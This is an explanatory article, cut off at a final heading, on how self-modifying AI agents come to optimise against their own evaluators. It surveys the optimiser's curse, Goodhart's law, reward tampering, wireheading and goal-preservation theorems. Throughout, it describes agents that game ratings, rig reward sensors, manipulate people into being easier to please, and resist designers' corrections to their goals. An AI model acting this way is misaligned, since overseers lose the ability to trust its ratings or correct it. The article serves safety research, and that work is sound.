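# Self-deception in self-modifying agents that optimise against their own evaluators

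## How choosing the best-rated plan also selects for rating errors

A self-modifying agent can change the code, goals or decision procedure behind its own later behaviour. To choose among possible changes, it has to rate them, and some ratings will be wrong. If the agent searches for the change with the highest rating, it may install one that rates highly only because of an error. This is self-deception in the narrow technical sense that the agent's own search found the error in its evaluator that led it to accept the change. It requires no intent to deceive, and no part of the agent has to know that the rating is wrong. Researchers in decision analysis, statistics and AI safety have studied parts of this problem, mostly under the names of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law.

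*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes many existing systems built on language models in which the agent proposes an update to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new version of the model, and an automated procedure decides whether to apply it. The paper calls this procedure a gate. It may be a test suite, a learned model of human approval or an automated reviewer. Once the part that writes proposals can anticipate the gate, it can "optimize the gate" instead of the intended goal, a failure the paper describes as routine.

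An agent that maintains its own source code might write a batch of candidate patches, rate each one and install the patch with the highest rating. Each patch is a plan, a course of action open to the agent. The agent's evaluator produces the ratings, for example by running some tests and predicting how many more tasks the agent would complete after the change. Installing a patch is a self-modification, an action that changes the agent's own future policy, goals, evaluator or code. The designers care about a patch's true gain, but the agent can compare only ratings.

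### Four ways a bad patch can win

A worthless patch can reach the top of the ranking in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

The simplest cause of a rating error is a mistake in the evaluator. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. The reward calculation ran exactly as the designers had written it. A plan that gets a high rating by exploiting such a flaw is an adversarial input.

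Tampering with the evaluator's machinery is different because the evaluator's calculation no longer matters. Reward tampering means raising the recorded reward by interfering with how a system computes, stores or reports it. Krakovna and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value.

An agent can also replace the goal while leaving the machinery intact. In another of their examples, a traffic-routing system could nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, then score well on the preferences it had shifted. The patch-writing agent would do something similar if it installed an edit that made its successor count closed bug reports instead of fixed bugs. The next section discusses theorems on goal preservation, which concern when an agent would reject such an edit.

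Finally, evaluators with the right standard can still give wrong ratings if the evidence they see is misleading. In a simulated grasping task, people judged the agent's attempts from a camera view, and the agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describes design principles that together remove the incentive for both. But an agent that never touches its evaluator or its sensors can still search until it finds a plan that the evaluator misjudges. Ordinary statistical noise in the evaluator's ratings is enough to cause this.

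### The optimiser's curse

Even if the evaluator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero across all patches, the installed patch will usually perform worse than its rating, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The top-rated patch ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator overrated it, and the overrating does not improve its performance in use.

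The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple model. Let V be a patch's true gain and X the error in its rating, both independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The rating is U = V + X. Since V and X have the same spread, a high rating owes as much to one as to the other on average, so the expected true gain of a patch with rating u is u/2. The ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best of ten ratings averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Half of that is real. Longer searches follow the same arithmetic:

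| Patches compared | Average rating of the winner | Average true gain | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Both the overrating and the true gain grow with the number of patches, so a wider search still helps here. A comment under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019) points out that the curse leaves the optimiser with less than it expected, but if some options really are better than others, it still does better on average by choosing the top-rated one.

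The disappointment is larger when the options are closer in true value. With three equally valuable options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, it averages 0.85. If the three options instead lie one standard deviation apart in true value, the average drops to 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it drops to 0.07. These last two figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper had printed 0.22 instead of 0.54. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. For thirty equal options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

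The problem is worse when some ratings are noisier than others. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent estimates them with errors of about $2. The other five lose $20 each, but the agent's estimates of those are off by about $100. At least one of the bad five will usually get an estimate that is far too high, and the agent picks a bad action about nine times in ten. A small bug fix to the agent itself is easy to test, but a rewrite of its planner or evaluator affects everything it does afterwards, so the rating of such a rewrite is likely to be much noisier. If so, choosing the highest-rated change will bias the agent towards deep changes to itself simply because it rates them less accurately.

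People with training in statistics make a version of this mistake too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers on data-driven decision-making published over the past decade in *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler. All but two used a method that gives overoptimistic estimates of a learned policy's benefit for this reason.

### Rare flaws and the tail of the error

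Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. But evaluators made of software also have bugs, and a bug can add far more points than any real improvement. We can add such a bug to the model by giving one patch in a million 100 extra points, regardless of its real value.

A search of 1,000 patches has a 0.1% chance of including a flawed patch, so its average result hardly changes. For a search of a million, the chance is 63%. When a search does include a flawed patch, a flawed patch wins, because the best ordinary patch rates only about 7. The 100 points have nothing to do with quality, so a lone flawed patch has an expected true gain of zero. (Sometimes the batch contains two or three flawed patches and the agent takes the best-rated, which raises the average to about 0.2.) Across all searches, an agent that examines a million patches now gains about 1.4 on average, less than the 2.29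 gained by an agent that stops at a thousand.

In this model, a wide enough search reverses the loss. A search of a billion patches would turn up about a thousand flawed ones, and since they all carry the same bonus, the agent would in effect be comparing them on their ordinary ratings. It would gain 2.29 again, but only after searching a million times as many patches. That recovery depends on every flaw being the same size. If flaws vary in size and the bigger ones are only somewhat rarer, each widening of the search uncovers a bigger bonus, and true quality never regains its influence on the choice.

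The difference depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. If true gain and error are both standard normal, a patch rated 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a gain of five and an error of five as to have no gain and an error of ten. The high rating is therefore good evidence of a good patch. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above ten occurs once in a thousand patches, while a true gain above five still occurs only about once in three and a half million. A patch rated 10 is then almost always a mediocre patch with a large error.

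*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on this tail. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. The 100-point bug is an example of the weak form. Flawed patches are no worse than average, so an agent that installs one gains nothing from its search.

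Harm can arise without any random error if the evaluator leaves out something that competes for resources with what it measures. In the forthcoming *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two good features, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Here, x could represent the speed of an agent's code and y its reliability. Resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither can fall below zero. An optimiser that looks only at x ends near x = 4.25, y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. An agent that starts with 3 of each, worth 6, therefore ends up worse off, while one that starts with 2 of each, worth 4, ends up slightly better off. Neth uses the second case against an earlier argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who had proved, for a class of models like this one, that maximising a partial measure drives every omitted feature to its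 lowest possible value. The theorem holds, but the amount of damage depends on where the agent started and how low the omitted features can fall.

### Correcting the ratings with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the agent to treat a rating as evidence about a patch and combine it with its prior beliefs about patches in general. In the normal model, if true gains have mean zero and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate is the rating multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With both variances equal to 1, the agent halves every rating. The winner among a thousand patches then has an average corrected estimate of 2.29, which matches the average gain it delivers.

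Halving every rating doesn't change the ranking, so the agent installs the same patch but predicts its value more accurately. The correction can change the choice when some ratings are noisier than others. A patch rated 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 is corrected to 2.4, while a patch rated 5 with an error of standard deviation 3 is corrected to 0.5, so the agent chooses the first. In Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions, this correction would help the agent avoid its mistake, provided that it knew which five estimates were poor.

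The difficulty lies in that proviso. In the example of the bug that adds 100 points, an agent that believes all its errors are normal finds a flawed patch with a rating near 100, halves the rating as the correction requires, and installs the patch with a forecast of 50 points, give or take 0.7. It gains about zero. An agent that had allowed for such a bug would treat the same rating as a sign of it, discard the patch, and install the best ordinary one for a gain of about 3.44. The agent must include the bug among its hypotheses, but a prior probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would be enough, because a rating near 100 is so improbable under normal errors alone.

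The best-known criticism of the Bayesian remedy concerns realizability, the condition that the truth be among the hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, had said of the plain noisy-measure problem that one could "just use Bayes!" Demski took this back in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). An agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so no probability distribution it can write down will contain the world as it is, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer hold. Keeping records helps somewhat, because an agent that has seen plans rated 4 turn out to be worth 2 can mark such ratings down, whatever its prior. Demski calls this calibration and thinks it deals with much of the ordinary noise. It cannot correct ratings the agent has hardly ever seen, and a wide search produces those. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research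 programme AI Safety Camp, similarly observes that the best-looking actions tend to lie away from the region where anyone has data, so the agent relies on its prior where the prior is least tested. The search may then exploit a flaw in the prior itself, or in the estimate of how noisy each rating is, as Yudkowsky notes.

The agent could try to hedge by spreading its belief over many candidate goals and choosing a plan that does well across all of them. Demski doubts that this is enough. Unless the true goal holds more than half the weight, a strong optimiser may find a plan that scores terribly on it but well enough on the others to make up the difference. A reply posted under the essay objected that this treats value as roughly linear. If the true goal involves steep losses whenever some key feature disappears, a plan that removes the feature will also have a low average score. The objection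 is fair, but it helps only if the agent's candidate goals include those steep losses, which requires someone to have thought of them.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal when somebody optimises the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that break the link between rating and worth, all of which can affect the patch-writing agent.

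Regressional failure is the same problem as the optimiser's curse. A plan's rating equals its true gain plus noise, so choosing the plan with the highest rating also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest and most fundamental kind of failure, because every inexact measure diverges from its goal at high values and no choice of measure avoids this.

In extremal failure, the rating tracks a patch's worth well enough among ordinary patches but not among extreme ones. The evaluator may have learned too simple a rule. From a history of ordinary patches, it might learn that shorter code has fewer bugs, and a hard search for short code will then arrive at patches that delete the error handling. Or the rule may be right for ordinary patches but stop holding at the extremes. Patches that use less memory may run faster, until the code stores so little that it has to recompute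 everything. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as the more worrying kind because the agent's behaviour changes sharply and with little warning.

Causal failure happens when an agent acts on the measure instead of selecting by it. Suppose careful programming produces both thorough comments and reliable code. An agent that picks the best-commented patch from an existing pile will usually get a reliable one, but adding comments to a poor patch doesn't make its code reliable. This can happen even when the agent isn't uncertain or mistaken about anything, because its own intervention destroys the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the measure as causal failure, such as a teacher changing grades, so much of reward tampering belongs in this category.

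Adversarial failure requires a second agent with goals of its own, but the parts of a single self-modifying agent can be opposed in the same way. If the component that writes patches learns from which patches get through, it is under pressure to produce whatever the gate accepts, which makes it something close to an opponent. Moser and colleagues take this to its limit. For any gate that always halts with a verdict, there is a patch that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject". The gate must therefore either accept a bad change or reject a good one, so no such gate can accept exactly the changes that are improvements. The same is true of a randomised gate that is allowed a chance of error of up to one third.

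The proof relies on a contrived patch and requires a lot from the gate. A gate can keep out every bad change by rejecting all changes, including good ones. Real gates fall somewhere between that and what the proof requires, and Moser and colleagues show that guarantees are possible again when the test has a fixed time limit and the number of proposals is finite. But those guarantees apply to the score on the time-limited test, which a search can exploit.

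### Heavy-tailed error under a penalty for change

One natural precaution is to make the agent pay for straying from its present behaviour, on the theory that ratings are reliable near what the evaluator has already seen. Developers of language models use such a penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which a model learns to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Training maximises

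E[U(π)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where U(π) is the reward earned by the trained policy π, π₀ is the base policy from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It averages log(π/π₀) over the outcomes that π produces, in units called nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty does not protect against a faulty reward when the errors are heavy-tailed. The proof takes the base policy and moves a little probability onto outcomes with enormous errors. With the earlier tail, where an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, raising the chance of an error above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were standard normal, the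 same increase would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. Moving probability further out along a heavy tail can produce what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy gets arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little divergence while its true value stays no better than the base policy's.

They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without bound. The results are similar if the agent drops the penalty and picks at random from the options rated above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true value of the chosen option approaches the average if error is heavy-tailed, under some further conditions, but becomes very high if the tails are light enough.

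Kwa and colleagues examined which case describes real reward models by testing two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, then used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for adversarial token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results cover only two small models and one search method, and Kwa and colleagues could not rule out heavier tails elsewhere among the possible inputs.

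The assumption that errors are independent of true value is the less secure one. Other researchers have measured over-optimisation of learned reward models, in which true performance falls as reward rises, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because errors depend on true value. They give an example in which light-tailed errors don't prevent the problem. True value is standard normal. Options worth between −1 and 1 get ratings with an error of standard deviation 2, and all others get exactly the rating they deserve. The ratings are therefore unbiased at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the options that pass stays below 1 instead of growing without limit, because mediocre options with lucky errors are far more common than options good enough to deserve the same rating. An evaluator of patches could easily behave this way if it rated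 excellent and terrible patches accurately but the rest imprecisely.

Training won't necessarily find the worst policies. They are one family among many that score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to drift far from the base policy than to settle on a tiny change that gets a very high reward. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but where large outcomes matter, as with a trading agent's profits, it would also remove the agent's reason to pursue them. A self-patching agent might make a change that affects its behaviour in only one run in 100,000 but triggers an enormous mistaken rating in that run. A limit on the average departure from present behaviour would not rule out this change.

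## The view that an agent judging changes by its present goals is safe

Many researchers expect a rational agent to protect its goals, even if it faces no penalty for changing them. If the patch-writing agent's present goal is to fix bugs, it will reject the edit that makes its successor measure success by closed bug reports, because it can predict that the successor would fix fewer bugs. On this view, the danger comes from agents that judge a change by the goals they would have afterwards, or that fail to foresee how the change would affect their behaviour.

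### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the best-known version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. A change to a system's own software affects everything it does from then on. A faster algorithm keeps helping, so almost any capable system has a reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly alters its goals does lasting damage, judged by the goals it has when deciding whether to make the change. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist. It would spend its future working against what it used to value. A system that can foresee this will study itself before changing anything, make its goals explicit and guard them.

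Omohundro allowed for exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world. A utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms the agent, and reveal this to its opponent as a deterrent, a case that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a paper on Omohundro's website, adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present goals, which favour it.

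Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it stops pursuing it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational when she makes that decision, since she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that prevents one.

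The reply is convincing if Marian judges her options by the goal she has when she chooses. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could maximise the total value of future states as judged either by its present values or by the values it will hold when each state arrives. Only the first kind of agent has a reason to protect its values, and the second would like to switch to values that are very easy to satisfy. Goal preservation therefore depends on how the agent evaluates plans, as well as on its intelligence.

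### The Gödel machine and Hibbard's proposition

An agent could also refuse to change itself until it has proved that the change is worthwhile. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program of this kind. Its initial code includes a proof searcher and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function. The machine rewrites any part of its code as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful. The proof must also show that continuing to look for a better rewrite would not be worth more, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. In his history of the field, *2006* (2007), he notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

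Requiring a machine to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it removes one source of self-deception. A wider search can find more rewrites that are rated too highly by chance, but it cannot find a valid proof of a false statement from true axioms. If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, however, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and its search will use a false axiom as readily as a true one. The requirement also rules out every improvement whose value the machine cannot prove.

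Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, obtained a related result for agents that calculate expected values instead of searching for proofs. In Hibbard's model, a policy π responds to the history of events h by choosing both an action a′ and the policy π′ to follow from then on. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′),

where u is the utility function and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later utility less weight. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow. The agent's own policy, π\*, always chooses the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard's proposition is that π\* will always choose to keep itself, provided that the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement.

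The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent could do strictly better by switching to another policy. Since the value of switching is an average over possible observations, the other policy must do strictly better than π\* after at least one observation. It could do so only by choosing a better pair of action and next policy at that point. But π\* already chooses the best pair available, so no such policy exists.

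### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent have this protection. In their model, at each time step t, the agent chooses an action and then receives a percept, which may include a reward. One part of the action affects the world, such as a move in chess, and the other selects the policy πₜ₊₁ that the agent will follow from the next step. In a second version, the action instead selects the next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and the agent then follows a policy suited to it. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what real agents can do.

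Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value Q of an action. In each, E is the expected value, hₜ is the history through step t, and V(π, hₜ) is the value of following policy π after that history, calculated by the same method. The ignorant and realistic agents use uₜ throughout that calculation.

| Agent | Value of an action | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act in it |
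|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q = E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ · V(π, hₜ)] | Whichever is installed by then | The present one |
| Ignorant | Q = E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ · V(π, hₜ)] | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | Q = E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ · V(πₜ₊₁, hₜ)] | The present one | Whichever is installed by then |

By Theorem 14 of the paper, the hedonistic agent can do no better than to install a utility function that always returns 1, whatever the agent does in the world. This gives it a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest value any plan could have.

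The ignorant agent has no such motive, but under Theorem 15 it has no reason to avoid the change either. It expects its present policy to go on choosing its actions, so replacing its next policy with any other does not alter the value it calculates. It may therefore damage itself by accident, for example by breaking its own circuitry.

The result that supports the view is Theorem 16. Suppose the agent starts with a policy that maximises realistic value, and neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. Then every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen:

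Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

This holds because an agent that has chosen optimally up to step t always has a better option than a successor that would act badly after some possible percept. It could take the same action in the world and install its original policy instead, which would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every percept some probability, this option has a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not choose the bad successor. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that it should never reach.

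Theorem 16 is stronger than Hibbard's proposition, which shows only that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified and which also holds for ignorant agents. Under Theorem 16, no optimal realistic agent makes harmful changes to itself, however it breaks ties. Such agents can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting their code to run faster with the same behaviour. Designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which would be hard to do without also ruling out useful changes.

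### The chess agent and "return 1"

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its own utility function to "return 1". Suppose each game is one time step, worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that the agent now wins 60% of its games but would win 5% after the change, because it would have no reason to choose good moves. The change takes effect after the current game.

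| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of installing "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.00 | 10.00 | Install |
| Ignorant | 6.00 | 6.00 | Either |
| Realistic | 6.00 | 1.05 | Keep |

With this discount factor, a constant amount per game adds up to ten times that amount, so winning 60% of games is worth 6. The hedonistic agent counts the current game and all later ones as worth 1 each. The ignorant agent expects to go on winning 60% of its games either way, so if it happens to install the change, it will win far fewer than it predicted. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.9 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.45, from the rest. The total is 1.05, which is less than 6, so it refuses the change. It would refuse even if its later winning rate fell only to 59%, because the total would then be 5.91.

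### Judging the future with the present evaluator

To build something like the realistic agent, designers have to stop it from maximising its evaluator's future output. A reward maximiser predicts what its evaluator will report after a plan, so it gives a high rating to a plan to rig the evaluator. Abram Demski contrasts this with an observation-utility agent, a term he takes from Daniel Dewey, which predicts the future a plan would lead to and rates that future with its current evaluator. This agent gives a low rating to a plan that rigs the evaluator and leaves the bugs unfixed, as long as its prediction includes the bugs and its current evaluator takes them into account.

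In their separate work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Schmidhuber. They analyse it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward.

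The basic diagram has a world state, a reward and a reward function for each time step. Each action has one arrow to the next state and another to the next reward function. Each reward has arrows from the state and the reward function at the same time step. The first action can therefore affect the second reward by changing the second reward function, and an ordinary reward maximiser can use this path to raise its reward without doing its task. If the agent instead judges all future states by its first reward function, the second reward function no longer has an arrow to any reward that the agent counts. The agent cannot tamper with the first reward function because it was in place before the agent acted.

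But a longer path remains. The second reward function affects the agent's second action, and that action affects the third state, which the first reward function evaluates. An agent that takes this into account is the realistic agent again, and it has a reason to preserve its reward function. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it will choose all its later actions under its present reward function, even when it won't. This removes the longer path too, so the agent has no reason to protect or change its reward function.

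The preservation result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world will develop, and evaluates states of the world without referring to itself. Omohundro's exceptions violate these assumptions. When an agent reveals that it values retaliation, its utility function influences its opponent directly, and a utility function that takes up scarce memory also affects the world directly. A utility function that rewards its own stored value refers to itself.

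Everitt and colleagues show what each design does in a small grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the mistake, and standing on either of two other squares flips the value of rocks or diamonds. An optimal reward maximiser sets both values to +1 and collects everything. The agent that preserves its reward function avoids all three squares and collects rocks. The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

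The agent with the strongest motive to protect its goal also protects any mistake in that goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If the designers meant it to learn its values by updating that function over time, it would have a reason to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

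A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, gives a simple case in which an agent must judge by something other than its present goal in order to learn. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace, and it doesn't know where you are. It gives equal weight to two utility functions, one favouring each place. A successful delivery is worth 1, and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges by its present mixture, either destination is worth 0.5, and checking first lowers this to 0.4. If it judges by the utility function it will have after checking, checking first is worth 0.9.

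An agent can avoid this problem without giving up its present goal if that goal is to satisfy preferences it doesn't yet know. Everitt and colleagues describe such agents in their work on reward tampering. In the grid world, an agent of this kind visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. But its designers must specify how corrections relate to the intended goal, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

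### Agents that keep the goal and corrupt the reward

In the original chess example, the agent's utility function is the reward it receives. Suppose the agent finds another bug that lets it make the chess program report a win in every later game. With the same numbers as before, the realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.9 × 1 × 10, or 9, from the rest. The total of 9.6 is more than the 6 it expects from honest play, so it corrupts the program. It has judged the plan by its present goal, foreseen the consequences correctly and left its utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out.

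Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied the problem with an imaginary device they called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. They considered how four kinds of agent would use it:

- A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward, programs the box to report the highest possible reward. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.6, Ring and Orseau's formula implies that it will do this once it is about 71% sure that the box exists, if not sooner.
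- A goal-seeking agent, which aims to reach some goal quickly but recognises success only by its observations, programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by correctly predicting what it will observe, makes the box produce a predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from data it wrote itself.

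Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy becomes identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. The reinforcement-learning agent protects its goal and code so that it can keep receiving the false reward. They add that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. Schmidhuber's example of a utility function for the machine is expected future reward, so a proof that the box increases reward would count as a proof that using it is worthwhile.

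Omohundro's answer was to define goals by what happens in the world. A chess robot that maximises the number in its record of games won can simply increase the number, but a robot whose utility depends on winning actual games gains nothing from doing so. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in two formulas. (Wireheading is a common name for this kind of tampering.) A reward maximiser chooses the action a with the highest value of

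Σ P(s given a) · P(r given s) · r,

where s is the resulting state of the world and r is the reward the agent observes. A utility maximiser uses

Σ P(s given a) · u(s),

which leaves out the observed reward altogether. The drawback is that somebody has to write u, and this is hard when the task is vague or when the designers can't interpret the agent's internal representation of the world.

Hibbard's version calculates utility from a model of the world that the agent learns from its observations and actions, which gives the agent a reason to keep its observations accurate. In one example, the agent earns utility by matching a variable in the environment that it can predict with certainty on three steps out of four. It averages 0.875 if it keeps watching the variable, but only 0.5 if it replaces its observations with ones of its own. Hibbard showed this in two small examples and did not prove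 it for a broad class of agents. The reason to keep observations accurate also disappears once the agent has perfectly learned a deterministic world, because it no longer needs to observe anything.

Everitt and Hutter instead keep the reward but treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function. Without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. They therefore forbid any action after which the agent's forecast of the reward would differ from what its beliefs about the utility function imply. Suppose the reward can be 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which chess positions are good. Its beliefs then imply that a reward of 1 has a probability of one half. If it rigs its sensor, it will expect a reward of 1 with near certainty, and this mismatch rules out the action. Everitt and Hutter prove that the restricted agent chooses actions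 only for their effect on the world, as judged by its current beliefs about the utility function. The proof covers a single decision, and how to choose initial beliefs that meet its conditions remains an open question.

An agent that gets its rewards from people might also manipulate them. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) describes a dilemma. If the agent follows human values as they change, it has a motive to make people easier to please. If it judges by human values as of a set date, and its designers have programmed it to move that date forward from time to time, it has a motive to delete that part of its program. Hibbard proposes assigning zero value to past actions that made people easier to please, so that the agent learns to avoid similar ones. This depends on how well the agent generalises from past actions, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine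 a proof that it would work.

### Exact maximisation and intact beliefs

Theorem 16 also requires the agent to start with a policy that maximises expected utility exactly. Such an agent has nothing to gain from self-modification except savings in computing time or memory. An agent that still has much to gain does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not cover it. A later section discusses results for such imperfect agents.

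The view also requires that the agent's way of predicting the world stay the same through every modification. In the model it does, because an action can replace the agent's policy or utility function but not its way of predicting. A real patch might alter the code that makes the predictions. Later versions would then judge further patches by the same goal but with worse predictions, and they might have no way to notice. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its present predictions to find out whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate. It has to compare the predictions from both methods with what has already happened.

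Finally, the agent in the model knows what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, and it matters most for self-deception. Suppose the chess agent expects a patch to raise its winning rate from 60% to 70% without changing its goal. It calculates a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10, or 6.9, and installs the patch. If the patch instead ruins its play and it wins only 5% of later games, the true value is 1.05, just as it was for "return 1". Under the realistic formula, the agent rejected "return 1" because it correctly foresaw the damage. An agent that searches thousands of patches for the highest forecast is likely to find some whose damage it does not foresee. This is why Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that judging changes by present goals does not fix rating errors.

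## The view that agents should not aim for high ratings

Turner made his case in three essays in 2022, the first with Garrett Baker. He doesn't dispute that an agent which rates the future with its present evaluator loses its motive to tamper with that evaluator. But he objects that an agent which wants a highly rated plan will look for futures that its present evaluator overrates, and will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. He concludes that designers should abandon agents that aim for high ratings, however good the evaluator, and instead build agents that care about results in the world and use ratings only as a tool.

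### What counts as a grader-optimiser

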